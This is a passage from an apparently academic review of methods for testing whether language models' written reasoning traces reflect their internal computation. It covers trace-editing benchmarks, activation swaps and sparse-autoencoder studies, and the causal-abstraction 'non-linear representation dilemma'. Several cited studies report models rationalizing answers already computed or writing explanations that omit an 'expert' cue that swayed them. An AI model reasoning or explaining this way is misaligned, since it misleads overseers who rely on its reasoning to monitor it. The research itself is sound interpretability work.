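GPT-3.5 sometimes corrected the edited step instead of following it. In one of Tan's problems, seven bottles of soda cost $21, four bottles of water cost $8, and David wants three sodas and two waters. The trace correctly gave the price of one bottle of water as $2, and the edit changed it to $49. GPT-3.5 continued with "Oops", restored the $2 and answered $13. The causal model predicted $3 \times 3 + 2 \times 49 = 107$, so the edit counted as a failure. In many other failures, GPT-3.5 continued as if the edited number weren't there.

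An open correction and a silent one lead to the same answer but provide different evidence. As Tan points out, GPT-3.5 could not have noticed the $49 without reading it, so the written number affected what came next. The model must also have had some way to get the $2 without relying on the written number. When a model goes back to the old value without comment, we can't tell whether it rejected the edit or never used that part of the trace.

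For the raspberry trace, the main possibilities after changing 120 to 206 are:

| What the model writes next | Has the answer changed? | Is it the answer the trace predicts? |
|---|---|---|
| "206 + 67 = 273" | Yes | Yes |
| "206 + 67 = 283" | Yes | No |
| "That should be 120", then 187 | No | No |
| "120 + 67 = 187", without comment | No | No |

A changed answer shows that the step has some influence. An abstraction test also requires the new answer to match the one the causal model predicts. The model that writes 283 may have added badly, or it may be doing something quite different from what its trace describes.

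A correction can reasonably be interpreted in two ways. One is that the trace is wrong about the model. According to the trace, the total depends only on the product and the loose fruit. If the model restores the 120, the total also depends directly on the 6 and the 20, so anyone who relied on the trace to predict the effect of a wrong product would have been misled.

The edit also inserted the claim that 8 divided by 4 is 49, which GPT-3.5 would hardly ever write itself. Its reaction may therefore reveal little about how it treats its own correct steps. Similarly, an accountant who adds up a page of subtotals is using them, even if she would stop and recheck one that looked absurd.

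This defence is fair, but if contradicting the question excuses a failure in the written trace, it should also excuse a circuit hypothesis that fails when activations are swapped. Replacing a hidden product of 120 with 150 also creates a state that no question produces, since the input still has 6 clusters of 20. However, we should expect more corrections in text, because the whole network processes a written number again each time it produces a token, while a swap in the middle layers leaves only the remaining layers to detect the conflict.

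The defence is also weaker for modern reasoning models. Lee and colleagues found that these models regularly check and correct their own steps, so a mistake in the trace is normal for them.

A correction therefore refutes the simple causal model, in which the written product determines the total, but not the broader claim that the language model reads what it has written. We could add a correction step to the causal model, as in the earlier example of a trace that backtracks. But if that causal model assumes the language model corrects every error, it predicts 187 whatever product we write in, and a language model that ignored its trace would also answer 187. The inert-site floor rises from nearly zero to 100%, and we can't use the final answer to tell the two cases apart. We would have to check the text for the correction itself, or edit a step that the question doesn't determine, such as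 an arbitrary choice of starting point. Changing that kind of step introduces no error for the language model to correct.

Khanzadeh reversed the first step of GPT-4o's traces and counted every return to the original answer as a violation. In one case the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, but the final answer was almost identical to the original. The reported violation rates are 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. These rates deserve little weight, because the setup describes 500 questions while the discussion reports 30 traces, and the 92% and 96% rates would together need at least 35. The pattern is still plausible, because a model that can produce the answer without the step can recover from a false premise, and Khanzadeh notes that GPT-4o often identified the contradiction before returning to its first answer. This shows that the false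 step did not control the answer, but the model may still have taken it into account.

### Planting an argument in a reasoning model

Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran the largest of these tests on newer models. Their benchmark, *RFEval*, has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics, law and the review of scientific papers. They tested 12 open reasoning models, including several from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

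For each problem, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. Han and colleagues placed this argument at the start of the tested model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They kept only cases in which the planted argument supported a different answer from the one the model had reached on its own, because otherwise an unchanged answer would not show whether the model had followed the argument.

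The test has two parts. The output must be consistent, both with and without the planted argument. Each part must support the same conclusion as the part before it, or else explain what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. The planted argument must also have some influence, which means that the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer has to change. If $o$ is the original output and $o'$ the new one, a model is faithful on a problem when

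$$\text{consistent}(o) \;\wedge\; \text{consistent}(o') \;\wedge\; \text{influenced}(o, o').$$

Another run of o3 identified the conclusion of each part, and its labels agreed with human annotators' labels at an F1 of 0.95.

By this standard, the models were faithful in 50.3% of cases. Overall scores ranged from 26.1% for Mistral's Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The larger Qwen3 model did much better than the smaller one, but the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss scored 27.5%, lower than the 20-billion-parameter version at 32.1%.

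The models scored lowest on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest on legal questions (70.2%). Most failures were inconsistencies after the planted argument, including many silent corrections, where a model abandoned the argument without identifying its flaw. Han and colleagues suggest that a model must fix an error in mathematics or code before it can finish, while a legal question often has several defensible answers. If so, a low score in mathematics partly reflects how easily the model can recover the right answer.

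These scores are not comparable with Tan's percentages. Tan changed one number and checked whether the answer was exactly what the new number implied, whereas Han and colleagues planted a whole argument and counted any change of conclusion as influence. On a true-or-false question, the two criteria nearly coincide, because an answer that changes from "true" almost always becomes "false". On a question with four options, a model that switched from A to C after an argument for B was planted would still count as influenced.

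Their definitions also count open correction as a failure. A model that explains the flaw in the planted argument and returns to its first conclusion is consistent, but it does not meet the condition for influence, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. GPT-3.5's "Oops" would have been scored the same way.

Training appears to affect these scores. Han and colleagues compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models from different stages of training. After learning to imitate worked examples, MiMo scored 60.1% and Olmo-3 scored 61.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct final answers and the right format, reduced these scores to 46.3% and 50.9%. Perhaps a model that recovers from a bad step earns more reward than one that follows the step to a wrong answer. Tan had suggested that reinforcement learning might explain GPT-3.5's corrections. If this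 is right, some of what the benchmark counts as unfaithfulness is a skill that developers want.

The same experiment is hard to run on the leading commercial models. Han and colleagues report that providers often use safeguards, such as signatures on the reasoning, that make it hard to edit. When they put the planted argument into an ordinary conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's. If a model rejects a bad argument it attributes to the user, we learn little about how it uses its own reasoning.

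### A less confident model may not have followed the trace

The scores of Swaroop and colleagues measure only how much probability the old answer loses. If we write 206 into the raspberry trace, the probability of 187 will fall whether the model adds correctly and gets 273, adds incorrectly and gets 283, or produces nonsense. Swaroop and colleagues allowed for this by excluding traces with scores above 8 from their training data, having found that such traces were usually incoherent.

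Training on the remaining high-scoring traces was meant to make models depend more on their reasoning. Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 1.16 to 1.71, but its accuracy fell from 50% to 41%. Without the part of the training that rewards correct answers, Qwen3-8B scored 3.14, but its accuracy was only 39%. With that part included, it scored 1.33 and got 87% right. The less accurate version was more sensitive to irrelevant steps, which is hard to regard as better reasoning.

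A small change would bring the measure closer to an abstraction test. We could measure how much more likely the predicted 273 becomes, instead of how much less likely 187 becomes. This requires an edit for which the causal model predicts a specific answer. Replacing the line about clusters with an irrelevant fact such as "143 - 61 = 82" doesn't qualify, because the causal model then has no product from which to compute a total.

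Graded measures have an advantage over a simple match because they can show how a model's dependence on its trace varies from step to step. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted steps at different positions and recorded the effect on the model's confidence. They tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each from GSM8K, PrOntoQA (logic puzzles about invented creatures) and a bracket-matching task. For example, they might change a step to $15 \times 2 = 32$, or change "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus".

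Their measure starts from a margin $M$, the amount by which the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best wrong answer. They divide this by the typical spread of that model's scores, so that they can compare models, and calculate the percentage lost:

$$100 \times \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{|M_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

If corrupting a step reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means the model became more confident in the right answer.

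On GSM8K, the margin fell by an average of 96.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5% for Gemma-2-9B. On the logic puzzles, it fell by 84.3% for DeepSeek-Coder and only 20.6% for Llama, while it grew by 52.5% for Gemma, even though Gemma solved 99% of the puzzles. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning on the puzzles rationalized an answer it had already computed.

That may be true, but the measure doesn't check what the corrupted trace implies. In one of their sample puzzles, Sam is a zumpus, every zumpus is an impus, and so on through two more kinds of creature. The question is whether Sam is a wumpus, and the answer is "false". Corrupting one of these rules would not make Sam a wumpus, so a model that stayed confident in "false" after such an edit could still be following the corrupted trace.

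Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage. After it, they argue, further steps contribute little, or even make things worse. They place the horizon 70–85% of the way through a trace, but the positions they list vary more than this:

| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1 | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
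| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Dependence peaks between about 63% of the way through and the very end. In the logic puzzles, Llama and DeepSeek-Coder depended most on the last step, so no later decline was possible. Gemma shows the clearest decline, also in the logic puzzles. Its average loss was already -22.9% at step 11 and later fell to -120.2%.

These curves are hard to interpret because Ye and colleagues cut off every step after the corrupted one. They acknowledge that a small loss could mean either that the model did not rely on the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. A large loss is also ambiguous, because the model both received a wrong step and lost the later ones. In the experiments of Swaroop and colleagues, deleting the rest of a GSM8K trace did far more damage than replacing one step and letting the model continue. Deletion can't fully explain the curves,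 though, since it should do the most damage near the start and the peaks came late. Repeating the experiment with the later steps regenerated would help to separate the effect of the wrong step from the effect of deletion.

### Testing only the traces that end well

Ye and colleagues tested only examples the model had answered correctly, to avoid confusing unfaithful reasoning with failure at the task. This precaution is common, but Pan and Pan show that it can bias the result.

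Each model received three versions of a generated arithmetic problem to solve separately. The factual version was the original. The intervention version replaced one intermediate line with a new value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)". The placebo version had an edit that should not change the answer.

Let $C$ be 1 if the model solves the original problem and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be 1 if it gives the right new answer after the intervention. Testing only correctly solved problems changes the success rate by

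$$\Delta = P(A=1 \mid C=1) - P(A=1) = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

When a model tends to succeed on the same problems in both versions, the covariance is positive and the selected sample makes the model look better. The formula requires no assumptions about why success on the two versions is correlated.

The largest run used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company ZhipuAI, on 1,000 problems in August 2026:

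| | New answer right after the edit | New answer wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem right | 299 | 216 |
| Original problem wrong | 208 | 277 |

GLM-5.3's success rate was $507/1000$ (50.7%) over all the problems and $299/515$ (58.1%) over those it had originally solved. Counting only the solved problems raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points. It also raised the rates of the three other models that made some mistakes, by 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, although the first two increases could easily be chance.

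Selection favours easier problems, which partly explains the gap. Differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. They also show that selection could in theory reverse a ranking. In a constructed example, one model succeeds on 45% of all problems and another on 70%, but when only correctly solved problems count, the first scores 50.4% and the second 30.8%. Such a reversal requires a model to have a shortcut to the answer that bypasses its reasoning, and they detected no shortcuts in their main runs.

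Even without selection, these success rates are surprisingly low. Two models that solved every original problem they were scored on gave the right new answer after an edit on only 53% of 17 problems and 60% of 20. These samples are tiny, but inability to do the original arithmetic can't explain the failures. Perhaps the models recalculated the edited line instead of accepting it. Results for the placebo version would show how often any edit at all leads a model to a wrong answer, but Pan and Pan used that version to check the problems and don't report its results for each model.

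Tan applied a stricter version of the same selection, rating the traces for 100 randomly chosen problems and keeping the 27 for which all three models had written a flawless trace with a correct answer. Command wrote such a trace for only 30 of the 100 problems, compared with 80 for GPT-3.5 and 73 for PaLM Bison. The experiment therefore covered nearly all of Command's flawless traces but only about a third of GPT-3.5's, and probably those for the easier problems.

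The selection allowed Tan to compare the models on the same problems, but the success rates are probably too high for GSM8K as a whole. We can't correct them by subtracting about 7 points, because Pan and Pan edited the problem rather than the trace, and the gap differed between models.

The claim that a model uses its trace doesn't require the trace to be correct. A model that writes "6 * 20 = 130; 130 + 67 = 197" and answers 197 may have used its trace, and changing the 130 would test this as well as an edit to a correct trace would. Tan suggests trying such edits on incorrect traces. Many of the 300 traces in the original sample were based on a misunderstanding of the problem, but all except 2 led to the answer the model gave. Without edits, this agreement doesn't show that the answers came from the traces.

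## Do the written steps match what the hidden states compute?

Editing a trace can show that a model uses what it has written, but not that its hidden states ever held the quantities named in the trace. To test whether they did, a researcher has to find each quantity inside the network and change it there.

For the raspberry trace, "6 * 20 = 120; 120 + 67 = 187", a full test could take its new values from the earlier source bush, with 5 clusters of 30 and 10 loose berries:

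1. Run the model on both questions and stop each trace just before the product, after "6 * 20 =" and "5 * 30 =".
2. Find a site that appears to hold the product at that point, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Copy the source's values at that site into the base run.
4. Let the model continue, and compare what it writes with the trace's own equations.
5. Do the same for the other quantities in the trace, on many pairs of questions that played no part in the search.

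If the site holds the product, the model should write 150 where it would have written 120, and then reach 217. The 217 adds little evidence about the hidden states, because by then the model can read the 150 in its own text. The 150 is more direct evidence, but a site that holds only the next number the model is about to write would produce it too. It is harder to pass by accident when the researcher also swaps the quantities that go into each calculation:

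| Hidden quantity taken from the source | Product the model should write | Total it should reach |
|---|---|---|
| Product, 150 | 150 | 217 |
| Number of clusters, 5 | 100 | 167 |
| Loose fruit, 10 | 120 | 130 |

The model's ordinary answers are 187 and 160, so copying an answer from either run can't produce any of these totals. The 100 in the second row is 5 × 20, which is not the product for either bush. A network that writes 100 has very probably multiplied the source's number of clusters by the base's fruit per cluster, as the trace describes.

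The researcher could also swap the hidden product but keep the written 120. If the answer still changed to 217, the hidden product would be affecting the answer without going through the text. The trace would then accurately describe a calculation that did not depend on the trace.

### Features that two runs share

One way to look for a trace's content in the hidden states is to break the activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activation vector $r$ into the long list of features $a$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

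$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, r + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps most entries at zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ so that a few active entries can rebuild the vector well. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a single concept.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used one shared autoencoder to compare two runs on the same question. In one run the model answered directly, and in the other it wrote a trace first. They recorded the activations at the position where the model gives its answer and listed the features that were active in both runs. Then they removed those features from the direct run and measured how much less likely the answer became:

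$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer} \mid r) - P(\text{answer} \mid r'), \qquad r' = r - W_{\text{dec}}\,[a \odot m].$$

Here $m$ is 1 for a shared feature and 0 for any other, so the product $a \odot m$ keeps only the shared features. The experiments tested five open models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on a set of logic questions, two sets of science questions and GSM8K.

Removing the shared features made the answer much less likely, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect. The drop was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

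The similarity of the two runs was a poor predictor of this causal effect. Wang and colleagues split the examples at the median, once by feature similarity and once by $\Delta p$. Among the high-similarity examples, 54% also had a high $\Delta p$, compared with the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated.

This is a good argument for intervening on activations instead of just comparing them, but the intervention doesn't test whether the model computed the equations in the trace. In the raspberry problem, the shared features might represent fruit, addition or numbers near 187. Removing them could make 187 less likely whether or not either run had multiplied 6 by 20. Wang and colleagues report a check that the shared features do more than identify the answer, but passing it doesn't connect any feature to a written step.

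The comparison could also give an accurate trace a low score. A model might reach 187 by rough estimation when it answers directly and by multiplication when it writes a trace. The features that support the direct answer might then be missing from the run with the trace, even if the trace describes that run perfectly. Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which both runs gave the same answer, which excludes problems where writing a trace changes the answer.

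They compared the features with the trace's wording only in case studies. In one, Gemma-2-9B answered a question about the decline of Chinese folk art. Some of its strongest shared features matched ideas in the trace, but other features with a large causal effect matched nothing in the text, and some of the text matched none of the strongest features.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, added features instead of removing them. They used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems. One prompt gave three worked examples before the question, and the other, direct prompt gave only the question. They copied features from the run with examples into the direct run and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

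In the larger model, copying just two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2 in one configuration. This made the answer about 25 times as likely, though it could still be very unlikely. In the smaller model, copying features did not reliably help and often hurt.

The copied features came from the second layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore concerns the effect of worked examples and doesn't test whether the written steps match the model's computation. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each type of prompt, so feature 17 in one may not represent the same thing as feature 17 in the other. The later study avoids this problem by using one autoencoder for both types of prompt.

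Randomly chosen features often helped more than the features that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread across many features. But almost any activations from a prompt with worked examples might help, perhaps by making the model more likely to give a number. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by copying features from a worked-example prompt about a different problem.

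Neither study tests a high-level model that predicts counterfactual values. Wang and colleagues check whether an answer becomes less likely, and Chen and colleagues check whether a correct answer becomes more likely. The raspberry equations give a narrower prediction, that a hidden product of 150 will lead to 217.

### Swapping equations and addends

Short algebra problems make the quantities in a trace easier to follow. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The prompt included three solved examples to show how to set out the steps, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

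To find out when each value became readable in the hidden states, they first trained a simple classifier for every position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value from the activations. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its trace, the best classifier predicted B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%. During the trace, these figures rose to 100% and 97.4%, and accuracy typically increased a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. In problems with an extra variable that the answer did not require, no classifier predicted that variable correctly more than 44% of the time.

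These results support the report claim for simple arithmetic, because the values were mostly absent from the hidden states before the trace began and present shortly before the model wrote them. But a value that can be read from the hidden states may not affect what the model writes next, so Kudo and colleagues also swapped activations between problems.

In their example, the base problem is A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, with the answer 6. The source problem is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, with the answer 7. They copied the source's activations into the base run for one whole equation at a time, across four layers, and counted a swap as successful if the base run gave the source's value.

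The swaps worked when they changed the equation the model was writing or the most recent one that supplied the value it needed. In Qwen2.5-7B, swapping "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on the value of B in the trace, but swapping the copy in the trace did change it. This fits the order of the written steps and is evidence against the model having worked out the values in advance.

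It is less clear which quantity each site holds. If a swap changed only B, from 4 to 6, the base equation A = 2 + B would give 8. Kudo and colleagues instead count 7 as a success, which is the source's own answer, like 160 in the raspberry test. To produce 7, the swap must transfer either the source's 1 along with its 6, or the finished sum. A site that held only B and worked exactly as the trace describes would therefore count as a failure.

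Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *Schrödinger's CoT* and come closest to the full test. They studied how the smaller gpt-oss model adds three-digit numbers, using 256 traces put into a standard format so that only the numbers varied. For 111 + 435, the trace included "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". If the model follows these written steps, an intervention that changes the 511 at the start of the second sum to 611 should make it write 641 next, the sum of 611 and the 30 from the base problem.

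They first made such changes in the text. The model wrote the predicted number 39.3% of the time on average across five steps, but only 21.1% of the time for the second sum. When they let the model continue after an edit, it openly corrected the error in nearly three quarters of the cases they checked by hand.

They then changed the activations at the same position, one layer at a time. The model mostly wrote the predicted sum when the change was in layers 5 to 19, and the original sum when it was in an earlier or later layer. A late change may come after the information has moved to other positions. For the early layers, Kang and colleagues propose that the model detects the inconsistent number and then attends less to it.

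To test this, they controlled the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. They saved the patterns from 20 unaltered addition problems and imposed them on traces with an altered number in the second sum. These were the results:

| Attention patterns | Model writes the predicted sum |
|---|---|
| The model sets its own | 21.1% |
| Copied from other runs with an altered number | 14.7% |
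| Copied from unaltered runs | 73.3% |

The middle row shows that imposing a pattern from another run causes the increase only when that run contains no error. This suggests that the model normally computes the sum from the addend much as the trace describes, but stops doing so when the addend looks wrong. A low score from an edited trace could therefore understate how much the model normally uses its written steps.

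The imposed patterns also prevent the model from reacting as it normally would, so 73.3% is not a better estimate of how it behaves when it encounters an error. The layer and attention results are for the second sum, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern.

This experiment specifies a quantity, a site in the hidden states and a predicted value that combines two runs. However, the site is the position of a number already written in the text, so the swap can show that the network adds 30 to the number at that position, but not that it computed 511 before writing it. Kang and colleagues also checked the next number in the trace, not the final answer.

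In models that reason without writing out their steps, swapping hidden states between problems can change the final answer as predicted. Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, describe a base problem in which Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 of the red, leaving 5 red balls and 13 in total. In the source problem, she has 11 red balls left. Replacing the base problem's 5 with this 11 should change the answer to 19, because she still has 8 blue balls.

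They tested which part of the model's stored information carries the 11. For each position, attention stores a key, which affects how much other positions draw on it, and a value, which is the information they receive. In two small models built on GPT-2, copying the stored values from the hidden reasoning steps made the predicted answer the most likely of the candidates in more than 99% of cases. The effect was much smaller when they copied only the keys or only the current hidden state, or when they used source problems that shared the answer or only part of the calculation. In several larger models with 8 billion parameters, the effect came instead from information stored while reading the prompt, so the location found in the small models doesn't hold for all models.

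These models write no reasoning, so the researchers take the quantities from their own description of the task. To test a written trace the same way, they would have to take the quantities from the text, find where the hidden states hold them before the model writes them, and predict the answer after each swap. None of these five studies does all three.

### Explanations written after the answer

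The report claim can also apply to an explanation written too late to influence the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The cause was a sentence added to multiple-choice questions, stating that an expert had concluded a particular wrong option was correct.

This cue made models choose the named option more often, by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 for Qwen3-8B and 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. For a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the cue changed the answer on 29.7% of questions. The models then completed an explanation of why they had chosen that option. In Qwen3-8B, 6.4% of the explanations credited the cue, and in each of the other three models, 1.8% or fewer did.

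An explanation that leaves out the cue's large influence is badly incomplete. But the computation that produces the explanation might still depend on the cue, for example if the cue affects which other reasons the model gives. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for the cue's influence in the hidden states.

One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the model's next-word predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a run whose cue named a different wrong option changed them by 0.189. So nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the cue had named. The Pythia experiment needed this kind of control.

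In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh took each pair of options and fitted a direction in activation space to the difference between activations when the cue named one option and when it named the other. These directions accounted for 94 to 97% of the variation in held-out differences. Eftekharizadeh then either erased the activations' component along a direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue. The replacement is an interchange intervention on a single coordinate. An effect of 1 would mean that the intervention changed the explanation run's next-word predictions as much as changing the cue in the prompt did.

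The strongest effect was only 0.0028, from erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B. This was clearly larger than the effect of random directions with a similar statistical spread, but that difference does not establish that the explanation uses the cue. Eftekharizadeh also fitted directions by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option each cue had named. These directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, with edits of about the same size.

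Unlike the inert-site floor, the scrambled-label control accounts for interventions that do change the output. It measures how much they change it when the fitted direction no longer matches the variable it is supposed to represent. Eftekharizadeh decided in advance that the control must reproduce less than half of the effect, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and this result did not meet that criterion.

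In Llama-3.2-1B, one result did pass. Replacing the component along the direction had an effect of 0.00047, which exceeded both controls in all three repetitions. However, this edit was about three times as large as the edits with scrambled labels and twelve times as large as those in random directions, and a larger edit might have a larger effect whatever it represents. In the test that erased the component instead, the edits were similar in size and the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

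The positive result has another possible explanation. The answer the model had to explain stayed the same when the cue changed, so the first cue agreed with the answer and the second contradicted it. The model may have been responding to the disagreement, not to the option the cue named.

The failures elsewhere don't show that the explanations don't depend on the cue. The experiment changed one direction at one position, but the cue remained in the prompt, where the model could still read it at later positions. The change might have only a small effect even on a model that relied heavily on the cue. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as leaving the causal link "not established", which seems right.

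### Testing a description by changing it

A separate system can also write the account of a hidden state. Researchers often have a language model describe what activates a feature, then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. When Chen and colleagues did this for the larger Pythia model, the descriptions scored an average of 0.056 with worked examples in the prompt and -0.013 without them, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Even the better descriptions predicted very little. A high score would still be only observational evidence, because a description can match when a feature is active without identifying what the feature does.

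A natural language autoencoder uses one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a few short phrases, and another copy to reconstruct the vector from those phrases. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the phrases only need to identify the activation for this to succeed, not describe what it does.

Researchers can test a description causally by changing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts how Anthropic researchers used the method on a model partway through a rhyming couplet. The description at the line break included a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed an activation vector from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model then ended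 the next line with "mouse" about half the time.

Like the full test of a trace, this test checks a prediction of a specific new output, and a success rate of about half is hard to attribute to chance. The result is good evidence that the difference between the two vectors can control the rhyme. But the edit may have introduced the idea of a mouse much as mentioning one in the prompt would, so the result doesn't establish that the original activation was a plan.

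An interchange intervention would take the new value from an actual run. The researchers could find another couplet for which the system describes a plan to end with "mouse", and copy the part of its activation that seems to hold the planned word into the run on the first couplet. If the description is right, the first couplet should then end with "mouse", and the rest of the line should still follow from the first couplet's opening.

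## Does a high score mean anything if the mapping can be chosen freely?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) considers only rotations and reflections of a network's activations, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any alignment map that loses no information about them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that this freedom can make a perfect score uninformative. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

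The proof makes five assumptions:

- We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we could with all the texts made from a fixed set of tokens.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that fits the algorithm, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
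- The network answers every input correctly.

All but the last of these assumptions are easy for a language model to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers almost surely produce different activations for different inputs, if we treat activations as exact real numbers. A model with a large vocabulary may have some tokens it can never produce, which would violate the assumption about answers, but the paper cites evidence that this is unlikely to matter in practice.

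### How the proof builds the map

Suppose a network answers every raspberry question correctly, and we want to show that it runs algorithm A, which multiplies before adding the loose fruit. The map can give each pattern of activations its own serial number and write that number into every coordinate. The coordinate we assign to the product then identifies the whole question, which determines the product. That coordinate "holds" 120 for the original bush because we can use the serial number to look up the bush and multiply.

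To make the swap, we put the serial number of the source bush (5 clusters of 30, with 10 loose berries) into the product coordinate and leave the serial number of the original bush in the others. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any pattern of activations not already in use. Some pattern makes the network answer 217, and so do infinitely many patterns close to it, so the proof can pick an unused one. It does the same for every other combination.

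To show that the same network runs algorithm B, which adds the last cluster at the end, we translate the combination into a pattern that makes the network answer 150 instead, without changing the network itself. Earlier, a swap could distinguish A from B only because we kept the site and its coordinates fixed. Here we do the sum 150 + 67 when we build the map, and the network just produces the answer we selected.

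The theorem proves only that such a map exists. Building it requires knowing how the network responds to every input, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not establish whether a researcher could learn the map from a limited number of examples, or whether a learned map would work on new inputs. Real computers also store activations with limited precision, so the endless supply of unused patterns is an idealization.

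### Maps that succeed on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They began with the hierarchical equality task, which compares two pairs of items. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. For the non-linear map they used a reversible network, whose input can always be recovered from its output. It had up to ten layers, so the map could be deeper than the network it was supposed to explain.

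With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the network had combined the two comparisons by then. With the ten-layer map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so that evidence disappeared.

They then applied the method to a network with random weights. With the most complex map, the best of five runs scored over 80% on test pairs not used to train the map. Each pair of items matched half the time, so a site with no effect would score about 50%. This result doesn't follow from the theorem, because an untrained network does not solve the task.

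Another algorithm copies the first item and then works out the answer in one step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect one should exist. The non-linear map scored over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on its training examples. It had enough capacity to memorize the small set but not the large one, so a flexible map doesn't automatically fit everything.

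The second task was indirect object identification (IOI), where a model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task in training. Yet with a non-linear map on the middle layer, the untrained versions of all four had a perfect or nearly perfect IIA, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two names.

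The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every tested step, including before training began. Linear maps approached a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

This pattern makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that IIA under linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

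Another result limits what the perfect scores mean. IIA was low when the people in the test sentences had names that never appeared in training. The learned map worked on new sentences about familiar names, but it did not capture a general way to identify the giver.

### Does every network implement every algorithm?

Philosophers had already debated a similar problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that implementing a computation is trivial if we define it loosely enough, since we can match the successive states of a physical object to those of a program. Many philosophers replied that the match must also respect causes and counterfactuals. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the theorem's maps also meet those conditions.

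Two of the three also helped develop the theory being criticized, but they largely accept the result. They agree that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of it. Such a map gives perfect control, at least in principle, because for every question about what would happen if a variable had a different value, some manipulation of the network gives the predicted answer. But they deny that a true claim of implementation is necessarily a good explanation.

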